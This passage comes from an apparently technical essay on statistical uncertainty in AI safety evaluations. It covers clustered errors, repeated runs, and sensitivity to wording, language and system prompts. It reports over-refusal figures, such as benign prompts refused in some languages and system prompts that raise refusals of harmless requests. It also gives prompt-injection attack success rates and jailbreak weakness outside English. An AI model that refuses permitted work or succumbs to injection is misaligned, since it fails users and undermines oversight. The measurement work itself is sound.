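Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005) use their own data to show how much a result can depend on the choice of item. They asked secondary-school pupils to rate the reasonableness of short texts on a seven-point scale. Four of the texts contained a "you too" fallacy, which answers a criticism by accusing the critic of the same thing, and four similar texts did not. Ratings varied within each group of four, sometimes considerably. With only one text of each kind, the experiment could have found either no difference between fallacious and sound arguments or the difference the researchers predicted, depending on which pair it used.

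The same authors reviewed 94 experiments that a Dutch journal of language research had published since 1977. Slightly more than half represented each category by a single text. Among the rest, 34 had statistics that they could check, and Clark's fallacy appeared in 32 of those.

Clark's remedy starts from two test statistics. F1 measures an effect against the variation between people, F2 measures it against the variation between items, and in an experiment of ordinary size a value above about 4 counts as significant. Clark combined them:

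min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2)

Min F′ is always smaller than either F1 or F2. Many researchers adopted a looser rule, which requires only that F1 and F2 each be significant. An effect with F1 and F2 both equal to 6 passes the looser rule, but its min F′ is only 3. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) showed in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the looser rule is biased towards finding effects. They also found correct tests in only 4 of 120 articles in a leading journal, according to Meuffels and van den Bergh.

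Most of the replies agreed that the problem was real but debated how to fix it. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, using F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But min F′ was very conservative when items differed little, so it would miss real effects. Raaijmakers and colleagues added that the right analysis depends on the design. If researchers match the items in the two conditions, or show every item in both conditions to different people, much of the variation between items cancels out of the comparison. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on R-bloggers, also argues that treating items as fixed is not always an error and that the correct approach is sometimes debatable.

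Some researchers defended single-text experiments by leaving it to later replications or meta-analysis, which combines many studies, to show whether the results generalize. Meuffels and van den Bergh reply that whoever makes a general claim must support it. That seems right for a developer's safety table too, since outsiders usually cannot repeat the test on new prompts of the same kind.

Clark's fallacy does not arise in a safety test with one run per independently drawn prompt, because the binomial margin already accounts for the random choice of prompts. Such a test also avoids the drawback that Forster and Dickinson found, because when prompts hardly differ, B is close to zero and the margins for the two rates are nearly equal. Testers do commit the fallacy when they run each prompt several times and count every run as a separate trial.

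The number of items then matters separately from the number of responses. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which applies Clark's point to brain imaging, observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many accept equally small sets of stimuli. In the September card, Anthropic introduces a test on influence operations, such as creating networks of fictitious citizens to post online. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. For a claim about influence operations in general, the variance between scenarios has to be divided by the 16 scenarios, not the 160 conversations.

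### What the prompts are a sample of

Whether to treat prompts as random depends on the claim that testers want to make. Meuffels and van den Bergh describe a substitution test, in which items are a random factor if researchers could swap one for another of its kind without changing the research question. Most prompts in a harmful-request test meet this condition, since one question about making illegal drugs can usually replace another. The 16 policy areas in Anthropic's table do not, because replacing targeted violence with a subject outside the list would change what the test is about. The seven languages are fixed for a reader who cares about those seven, but a reader who takes them to represent every language that people use has a sample of only seven.

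If testers decide in advance how many prompts each area gets, the binomial margin is slightly too wide even for the general rate. Chance cannot change the mix of areas, so the part of B that comes from differences between areas no longer contributes to the uncertainty. Suppose 16 areas have equal numbers of prompts, and the model is safe 98% of the time in fifteen of them and 70% in the other. The overall rate p is 96.25%, and differences between areas make up about 13% of p(1 − p). Leaving them out narrows the margin by about 7%. The general rate here is the rate for that particular mix of areas.

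A more serious problem is that testers rarely choose their prompts at random. Anthropic credits its policy experts with the multi-turn scenarios but does not say who wrote the single-turn prompts. An expert may write a prompt because it covers a known risk, tests the edge of a policy or once got a bad answer from an older model. Prompts chosen for these reasons can differ from the typical harmful request. Including many areas and languages improves coverage but does not make the selection random.

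Linguists face the same difficulty with corpora, the large collections of text they use to study a language. *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* argues that even carefully balanced corpora violate the assumption of random sampling. Corpora are hard to balance partly because nobody knows the true proportions of, say, speech and writing in the language as a whole. The true mix of harmful requests is not much easier to establish, and it presumably changes as people learn what a model will refuse.

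The general rate can still have a meaning for expert-written prompts if the population is all the prompts the same people might have written to the same instructions. The margin then shows how far the rate might have moved if they had written another batch of the same size. Even that requires each prompt to be written independently, which rules out translations or variants of one original. If the prompts differ systematically from what users send, the margin does not account for the resulting bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter on AI measurement, likewise says that larger sets of items and tighter intervals help with generalising to more items drawn the same way, but not to other wordings, formats or conditions of use.

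Some tests do sample from a real population of requests. To measure how often its cybersecurity safeguards block legitimate work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. If the sampling was random, the general rate is the share of all such sessions in that traffic that the safeguards would block, and a margin around it would describe real usage.

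Harmful requests are harder to sample in this way. If they are a small part of all traffic, a random sample would contain few of them, so the developer needs a filter to find them. In its tests on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic similarly sampled traffic from the probes that monitor its models. The population is then only the traffic that the probes pick up.

A developer who relies on expert-written prompts could at least ask the same experts for a second batch and compare the two rates. The closest comparison in Anthropic's cards is between Fable 5's claude.ai rates in July and September. The rate rose, but the updates behind the rise may have changed the grading as well as the prompts.

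## What goes wrong when repeated runs are counted as independent trials?

A tester who runs each of 1,000 prompts twenty times can report 20,000 trials. The ordinary binomial formula treats these trials as independent, although the test contains only 1,000 different prompts. The resulting margin can be several times too narrow for the general rate (across all prompts of this kind) and too wide for the fixed-set rate (on these 1,000 prompts).

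### How a denominator grows without new prompts

Several tests in the September card have many more trials than prompts. Anthropic ran 610 trials on the 61 malicious coding prompts and 160 on the 16 influence-operations scenarios. In one prompt injection test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in all.

Translation can have the same effect. If testers write a request in English and translate it into six other languages, they have seven prompts, but a model that refuses the English version will probably refuse most of the others too. Anthropic doesn't say whether its harmful requests in seven languages are translations of one another. If they are, and Opus 5 answered each one with thinking on and off, each original request produced fourteen trials.

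Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. Each extra trial in a cluster adds some information, but it adds less when outcomes within the cluster are more similar.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = B/(B + W)

Here B is the between-prompt variance and W the within-prompt variance. If every prompt has the same chance of a safe response, B and ρ are zero, and the result of one run doesn't help predict the next run of that prompt. If each prompt always gets the same result, W is zero and ρ is 1, so runs after the first add no new information.

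With N prompts and R runs of each, the correct variance for the general rate is (B + W/R)/N. A tester who pools all the runs in one binomial formula gets (B + W)/(NR) instead. Dividing the correct variance by the pooled one gives the design effect:

design effect = (RB + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

Leslie Kish proposed the design effect in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* applies it to several texts by the same person. The pooled margin is too narrow by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

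effective sample size = NR/(1 + (R − 1)ρ)

As R grows, this approaches N/ρ and never exceeds it.

In the earlier example, with 900 safe prompts and 100 uncertain ones, W is 0.025 and B is 0.0225, so ρ is 0.47. With twenty runs per prompt, the design effect is 10, so the 20,000 runs estimate the general rate only as precisely as 2,000 independent trials would. The pooled margin of ±0.30 percentage points is too narrow for the general rate, whose correct margin is ±0.96, and too wide for the fixed-set rate, whose correct margin is ±0.22.

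At ± 0.30, a supposed 95% interval would contain the general rate only about 46% of the time.

| Behaviour on 1,000 prompts, 20 runs each | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Pooled margin | Margin, general rate | Margin, fixed-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 95% of the time on every prompt | 0 | 1 | 20,000 | ± 0.30 | ± 0.30 | ± 0.30 |
| Always safe on 900, safe half the time on 100 | 0.47 | 10 | 2,000 | ± 0.30 | ± 0.96 | ± 0.22 |
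| Always safe on 950, never safe on 50 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | ± 0.30 | ± 1.35 | ± 0 |

The pooled margin is correct for the general rate only in the top row, where the prompts don't differ at all.

Even a small ρ widens the margin greatly when there are many runs. In the coding test with 8,000 attempts, 9.26% of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the pooled margin would be ± 0.64 points. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 21, the effective sample size about 380 and the margin ± 2.9 points.

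### Miller's clustered standard error

Using the design effect requires an estimate of ρ and clusters of roughly equal size. Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that needs neither:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, which treats all n scores as independent. The score of trial i in cluster c is s_{i,c}, and s̄ is the average of all the scores. The triple sum takes every pair of different trials in the same cluster, multiplies their differences from the average, and adds up these products across all clusters. A product is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Dividing the sum by n² turns it into a variance. If trials in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If trials in a cluster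 always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

If a model fails the same request in all seven languages of a test where the average score is 0.95, each of the seven scores is 0.95 below the average. The ordinary formula counts only the squared distances, which add up to 6.3. The products of pairs of distances add another 37.9, so this request contributes seven times as much to the variance as under the ordinary formula. If the model fails in only one language, the products add up to about −0.5 and slightly reduce the variance.

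When every prompt has the same number of runs, one can get practically the same result more simply by averaging each prompt's runs and computing the ordinary standard error from those averages. Miller recommends this for repeated answers and warns against pooling them.

He also compared the two standard errors, in percentage points, on real results from Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
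|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one maths problem | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. For MGSM it is about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, and the implied correlation ρ is about 0.28. The design effect is larger for DROP than for RACE-H, partly because DROP has about sixteen questions per passage and RACE-H about three, and partly because the implied correlation is higher in DROP, roughly 0.5 compared with 0.1.

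MGSM is the closest of the three to a harmful-request test in seven languages. If Anthropic's prompts were translations with the same correlation as MGSM's, and the printed margin ignored this, Opus 5's ± 0.16 should be about ± 0.26. Putting both thinking settings in the same cluster would raise it to about ± 0.34. The real correlation could be quite different, since refusing a request in Hindi and in French may have little in common with solving a maths problem in both.

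### Pooled margins in the September card

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, also recommends clustering standard errors whenever a test includes groups of related questions, because researchers might otherwise find a difference between models where none exists.

The election conversations suggest that Anthropic does not always follow this advice. Although there are only twelve scenarios, the margins for all five models on the API in the September card fit the pooled formula. Margins clustered by scenario would fit the formula for all five models only if the scenarios hardly differed in difficulty. With a ρ of 0.3, the margin around Fable 5's 88% would be about 11 points instead of 6.

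The card gives no margin for the browser test of prompt injection, but it includes enough detail to bound one. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), all of them in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The pooled margin would be ± 0.95 points. Miller's formula gives ± 1.57 points if the successes were spread as evenly as possible over those ten scenarios, and ± 2.54 if they were as concentrated as possible. The design effect is therefore between 2.7 and 7.2, so the 1,100 attempts provide about as much information as 150 to 400 independent ones.

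This also narrows the earlier range of 0.27% to 2.7% for the upper limit with all safeguards on, where no attack succeeded. If attempts are as strongly correlated with each other when the safeguards are on as when they are off, the limit is between about 0.75% and 2%. The test with safeguards on cannot confirm that assumption, because it produced no successes from which to measure clustering.

### Tests with only a few scenarios

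Miller's formula estimates the variance between clusters from the clusters in the test, and the estimate tends to be too low when there are few of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Anthropic's influence-operations suite, with sixteen scenarios, is in this range.

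Researchers can use simulation to correct for the dependence between repeated runs. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) treated its 22 tasks as clusters. The correction raised the p-value of its main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which didn't change the conclusion.

A correction can matter more when the p-value is close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined whether presenting a prompt as part of an evaluation changes how often a model refuses, and whether the change differs between a base model and its instruction-trained version. The comparison used 1,680 trials but only 20 items. For refusals, the p-value was 0.050 with the usual clustered formula and 0.062 when the researchers resampled whole items.

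*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes a correction that needs no simulation. The correction multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of clusters. For sixteen scenarios, t is 2.13. If a model behaved appropriately in 80% of the 160 influence-operations conversations and ρ was 0.5, the pooled margin would be about 6 points and the corrected margin about 16.

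The same paper tested the correction on simulated data in which a classifier was right 90% of the time on average and ρ was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true rate 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone, and 94.7% with the t correction added. With about 30 texts per person, resampling whole people gave worse coverage, which never reached 95% and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters, so its intervals probably need the same caution when there are few clusters.

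Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that Miller's clustered intervals failed on these too. They propose a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. One parameter controls how much the groups' rates differ, and the model estimates it together with the overall rate.

### How much repetition can gain

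The benefit of repeated runs depends on ρ, which testers usually don't know in advance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it for 16 models from five providers. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and dropped one after a technical fault left some responses missing. Each model attempted the other 99 problems five times with each of two prompt templates, a total of 15,840 runs. LeetCode's automatic judge accepted or rejected each program, which left little doubt about grading. The main figures below are for the more detailed template and exclude two models whose settings differed from the rest.

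The median ρ was 0.744, and values for individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With five runs and a ρ of 0.744, the design effect is about 4, so the 495 runs of a typical model give about as much information as 124 independent runs.

The formula predicts that a pooled interval will be 1.99 times too narrow for new problems. Zhou and colleagues checked this by resampling problems, and then runs within each problem, thousands of times. The pooled intervals were a median of 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set of 99 problems. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs. Its pooled interval is 8.6 points wide, but the correct width is 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the fixed set.

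In simulations modelled on three of the systems, pooled 95% intervals contained the general rate only 60% to 72% of the time, compared with about 95% for intervals from the two-stage resampling. Using that resampling, the researchers could tell the models apart in only 3 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

They also calculated the most that repetition can achieve. Compared with one run per problem, an unlimited number of runs reduces the variance for the general rate by a factor of:

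1 + W/B

This ceiling equals 1/ρ. Its median was 1.34, so for a typical model even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14%. The maximum possible narrowing ranged from 2% to 23% across models, and it is 31% in the 1,000-prompt example.

Whether that gain is worth paying for depends on the price of a new problem. Let c_p be the cost of adding a problem and c_g the cost of one run, so that N problems with R runs each cost N(c_p + Rc_g). For a given budget, the variance for the general rate is smallest at:

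R* = √(W c_p/(B c_g))

If new problems cost nothing, one run of each is always best. In the coding test, W/B was 0.28, so repeating runs is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. In the 1,000-prompt example, where W/B is 1.11, twenty runs per prompt would be best only if writing a prompt cost 360 times as much as running and grading it once.

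The exact number of runs per problem matters little. If five runs are best at a given price per problem, still using five would widen the interval by 9% if problems cost a tenth of that price, and by 1.3% if they cost ten times that price.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the main reason to repeat runs is to learn how the variance divides, which cannot be learned from one run per problem. Two or three runs give a rough estimate. When they estimated ρ from half the problems and compared it with the other half, the average error was about 0.1, and using all five runs only reduced it to 0.08.

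These figures come from one coding benchmark run at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. At a higher temperature, runs would vary more, so ρ would fall and repetition would help more. Most of the problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and a benchmark with more problems in between would also have a lower ρ. The problems were the newest on the site rather than a random sample. The calculations assume that runs of the same problem are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If a provider had returned a stored response several times, ρ would have looked too high. In a safety test, the requests, failure rates and grading are all different, so 0.744 is a poor guess at its ρ.

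*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports intraclass correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which asks questions that require several documents. With ten runs per task, the GAIA correlations give design effects from 3.7 to about 8.

Repeated grading of the same response has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, which judged each item ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More judgments of the same item could not have raised this above two, because the limit is 1/ρ.

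### Runs, brands and prompts as the unit

A single response can also supply many trials. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) studied which brands AI assistants recommend to shoppers and businesses. They collected about 37,000 runs from 215 prompts and checked the responses against a catalogue of 533 brands. Their main intervals are Wilson intervals that count each run-brand pair as a trial. When a leading brand came up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort recommended it 41.2% of the time, with an interval from 40.6% to 41.8%.

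The researchers warn that these intervals are too narrow if results cluster within prompts. In a follow-up with 50 prompts, they resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, got intervals "appreciably wider" than the Wilson ones, and relied on the wider intervals to decide which models differed. They don't give a single factor for the increase in width, which depends on how strongly each brand's results cluster within a prompt.

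Some safety researchers put even more into one cluster. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples, each cluster consists of a prompt, all its paraphrases and every response to them. In one of the paper's measurements, 195 prompt identifiers came from only 75 distinct prompts. The paper acknowledges that another of its measurements still counts each row of data separately.

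Kaur describes an older case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 prompts five times each and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts could have produced 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the responses went wrong in one of the four cases.

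## How much do safety results change with the wording and the run?

A model's result on a harmful request can change by chance between runs, or when the tester rewords the request. Changes between runs affect many individual prompts but mostly cancel out in the overall rate. A new wording or system prompt can shift the overall rate, sometimes by several times the binomial margin of error.

### Refusals that change between runs

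In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from the public sets AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to every request at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five random seeds at each. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance.

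Averaged over the four models, the five seeds did not all give the same label for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely next word, and for 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The share rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama, but only from 12.0% to 18.4% for Qwen 3.

Some of these flips would disappear in a table with only two labels. Across all twenty settings, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. Counting partial answers as compliance reduces that to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals reduces it to 11.4%.

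For Llama, Larsen also found that the label of a single response matched the most common label for the same prompt across all twenty settings 92.5% of the time. When the comparison was limited to the five seeds at one temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using three responses per prompt raised the overall agreement to 95.1%, and Larsen recommends at least three.

However, the most common label is a poor basis for a safety rate. A prompt that gets an unsafe response 30% of the time will have an unsafe majority in only 22% of three-run tests. For a prompt that gets one 1% of the time, this falls to 0.03%. Testers who run each prompt three times should therefore average the labels rather than use the majority label, which leaves out most of the rare failures.

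### Why flips cancel in the average

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts twice with the same settings, and 100 of them change label. Each change is as likely to go from safe to unsafe as the other way. If 50 go each way, the unsafe rate stays the same. Usually the split is a little uneven. Each change adds or subtracts one unsafe response, and the variances of independent changes add up, so the typical imbalance is the square root of the number of changes, which is 10 prompts here. The unsafe rate therefore typically moves by about 1 percentage point, even though 10% of the labels changed.

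In Larsen's test, 19.4% of the prompts is 170 prompts. Even if all 170 changed label between two runs, the rate would typically move by 13 prompts, or 1.5 points. The real movement would be smaller, since a prompt whose label differs in only one of five seeds has the same label in most pairs of runs. Opus 5's margin implies a test of about 53,000 responses. In a test that large, a rerun that changed 5% of the labels would typically move the rate by only 0.1 points.

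More flips don't imply more failures, either. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of responses, even though their labels were least stable at that temperature. Larsen suggests that the more random text may have been too incoherent to help with the request.

When a test has few tasks, changes in individual results between runs cancel out less in the overall rate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five AI agents five times each on 108 professional tasks and scored each attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks got different scores across runs. If 50 of the 108 tasks switched between passing and failing from one run to the next, the pass rate would typically move by about 6.5 points. Sediqin and colleagues cite a similar figure from a study of 60,000 attempts at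 software repairs, where the pass rate varied by up to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Both studies measure ability, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety test with a hundred staged conversations.

### Different answers at temperature 0

A model at temperature 0 makes no random choices, but its text can still differ between runs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

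Rounding makes results vary between runs only if the order of the additions changes. That order can change because a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip splits up its sums. When two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

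*GYROval* describes a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When the company switched to calculation routines whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, all 1,000 texts were identical. Settings that enforce this reduce processing speed by about a third, and commercial APIs don't guarantee it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic.

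Responses that differ in wording often get the same safety label. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeats differed in wording, but no safety label changed for either model. With 370 requests, the upper confidence limit on the share whose label would change is about 1%.

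Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0 were 5% to 12%, with smaller models and a grader that had three labels. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times for 154 requests, but the grader gave mixed labels to nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the grader alone.

### Rewording the same request

Rerunning a prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to a different wording, so Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested each of the 370 requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models responded to every version at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded whether each response gave useful help with the harm.

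The table shows the share of unsafe responses. The margins are ordinary 95% binomial ones for 370 trials.

| Model | Original wording | Lowest and highest of five wordings | Spread in points | Unsafe in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% (± 2.7) | 7.3% to 13.5% | 6.2 | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% (± 2.3) | 4.3% to 7.0% | 2.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% (± 3.7) | 10.8% to 15.1% | 4.3 | 20.5% |
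| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% (± 3.6) | 6.5% to 14.9% | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% (± 4.0) | 6.8% to 20.0% | 13.2 | 25.1% |

By chance alone, five estimates of the same rate from separate samples would span about 1.2 times the margin of error. The spreads for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no larger than that, but those for the other three models are 2.3 to 3.3 times the margin.

Much of DeepSeek-V3's spread comes from the indirect questions, which sometimes made the request milder and more abstract. The grader judged that 82.4% of them kept the original intent, compared with at least 91.9% for the other forms. Without the indirect questions, the spread falls to 6.2 points.

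No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the twenty comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In five of those, the new wording made the model safer, and in the sixth, GPT-4o-mini gave more unsafe responses in Chinese.

Changes between safe and unsafe responses can cancel out in the total across wordings, as they can across runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe responses to 56 of the 370 requests in each of the original English, Chinese and mixed forms. Yet 20 requests that got a safe response in the original got an unsafe one in at least one other form. Across the five models, such requests made up between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests. Each model also refused between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in at least one new wording after answering them in the original.

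These figures depend on the set of wordings. A sixth form could raise the last column of the table but not lower it, and three of the four alternatives used the same Chinese translation software, so they probably miss many ways people would phrase a request. The five models are also old by late-2026 standards. The wording of the grader's instructions can matter even more than that of the request. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of those instructions, and DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

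### Languages and system prompts

The refusal rate of a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, varied much less when researchers translated parts of each request. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), the model refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests across nine combinations of languages. These percentages are consistent with a set of 190 requests, so the highest and lowest rates would differ by four requests, which is about the size of the binomial margin.

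The effect of language can be far larger on harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often eight models refused benign prompts in many languages. One model refused 1.1% in Chinese and 26.8% in Belarusian, while another refused none in either. The first model's percentages are consistent with 187 Chinese prompts and 112 Belarusian ones, which would give the Belarusian rate a margin of error of about 8 points. The two sets of prompts evidently differed, but a gap of almost 26 points is much too large to be due to chance.

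*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human graders, found that safeguards against harmful requests tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The gap varied by type of harm, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. A single rate averaged over seven languages, like Anthropic's, would hide a weakness in any one of them.

Changing the system prompt can push nearly all the answers in one direction, so the changes don't cancel. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) combined the same requests with 72 system prompts, covering eight kinds of instruction at three levels of detail. Across 13 models and about 2.4 million responses, the refusal rate was 20.8% with instructions to refuse dangerous requests and 15.5% with the other kinds. Both rates are low because many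 of the requests were harmless. If the responses were evenly divided among the eight kinds of instruction, the binomial margin around 20.8% would be about 0.14 percentage points, much smaller than the 5.3-point difference between the two rates.

Gupta and Tanwisuth then asked whether the models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or simply refused more of both. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate these two effects. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. Then:

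discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A model with a lower criterion refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. The average criterion was 0.553 with a system prompt to answer directly and 0.302 with one to refuse, and it fell for all 13 models. Discriminability changed much less, and not consistently. With discriminability held at 2.4, close to the average, this drop in the criterion would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

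There is little evidence on the strongest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the binomial margin of error is up to 18 percentage points.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how assistants use long-term memories about a user, found no systematic difference between system prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.2's rate of sycophancy failures, for example, was 58% with all three. But the comparison used a subset of 50 samples, and all three prompts were general-purpose, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the models different priorities.

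In Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 4.86 points higher on claude.ai, with a system prompt, than on the API without one. The gap is nearly seven times the larger of the two margins of error. Part of the gain may come from the model refusing more readily, which could be checked by looking at its refusals of benign requests on claude.ai.

### Whether newer models are steadier

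Rewording hardly changes some recent models' results on certain tasks. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the fixed amount to find where each model switched, then repeated this with dozens of rewordings and irrelevant additions. The switching point barely moved for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it moved by almost a full token for Claude Opus 5, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the variants.

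*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly presented eight models with statements of opinion. Opus 5 was the most consistent, contradicting itself 5% of the time, compared with 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the same study, paraphrasing an 18-item questionnaire barely changed the models' average scores.

Opus 5 was thus the least stable model in one study and the most stable in the other, which is a reason not to infer the stability of refusals from either. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the newer models' stability to calculating the gamble's expected value, which has one correct result whatever the wording. A borderline harmful request has no single correct answer, and the least stable requests in Larsen's test were about copyrighted material, where the line between harmless and harmful is unclear. By his measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the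 15 about self-harm were.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model can score high on average and still fail often, even on questions with a clear answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions.

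The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all versions in a family, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Each of the five scored 100% when one success in four was enough, so all of them could solve at least something in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

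Some drop is unavoidable under a stricter rule. A model that gets each independent attempt right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The benchmark is also weighted towards questions that models get wrong, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the benchmark measures ability rather than safety.

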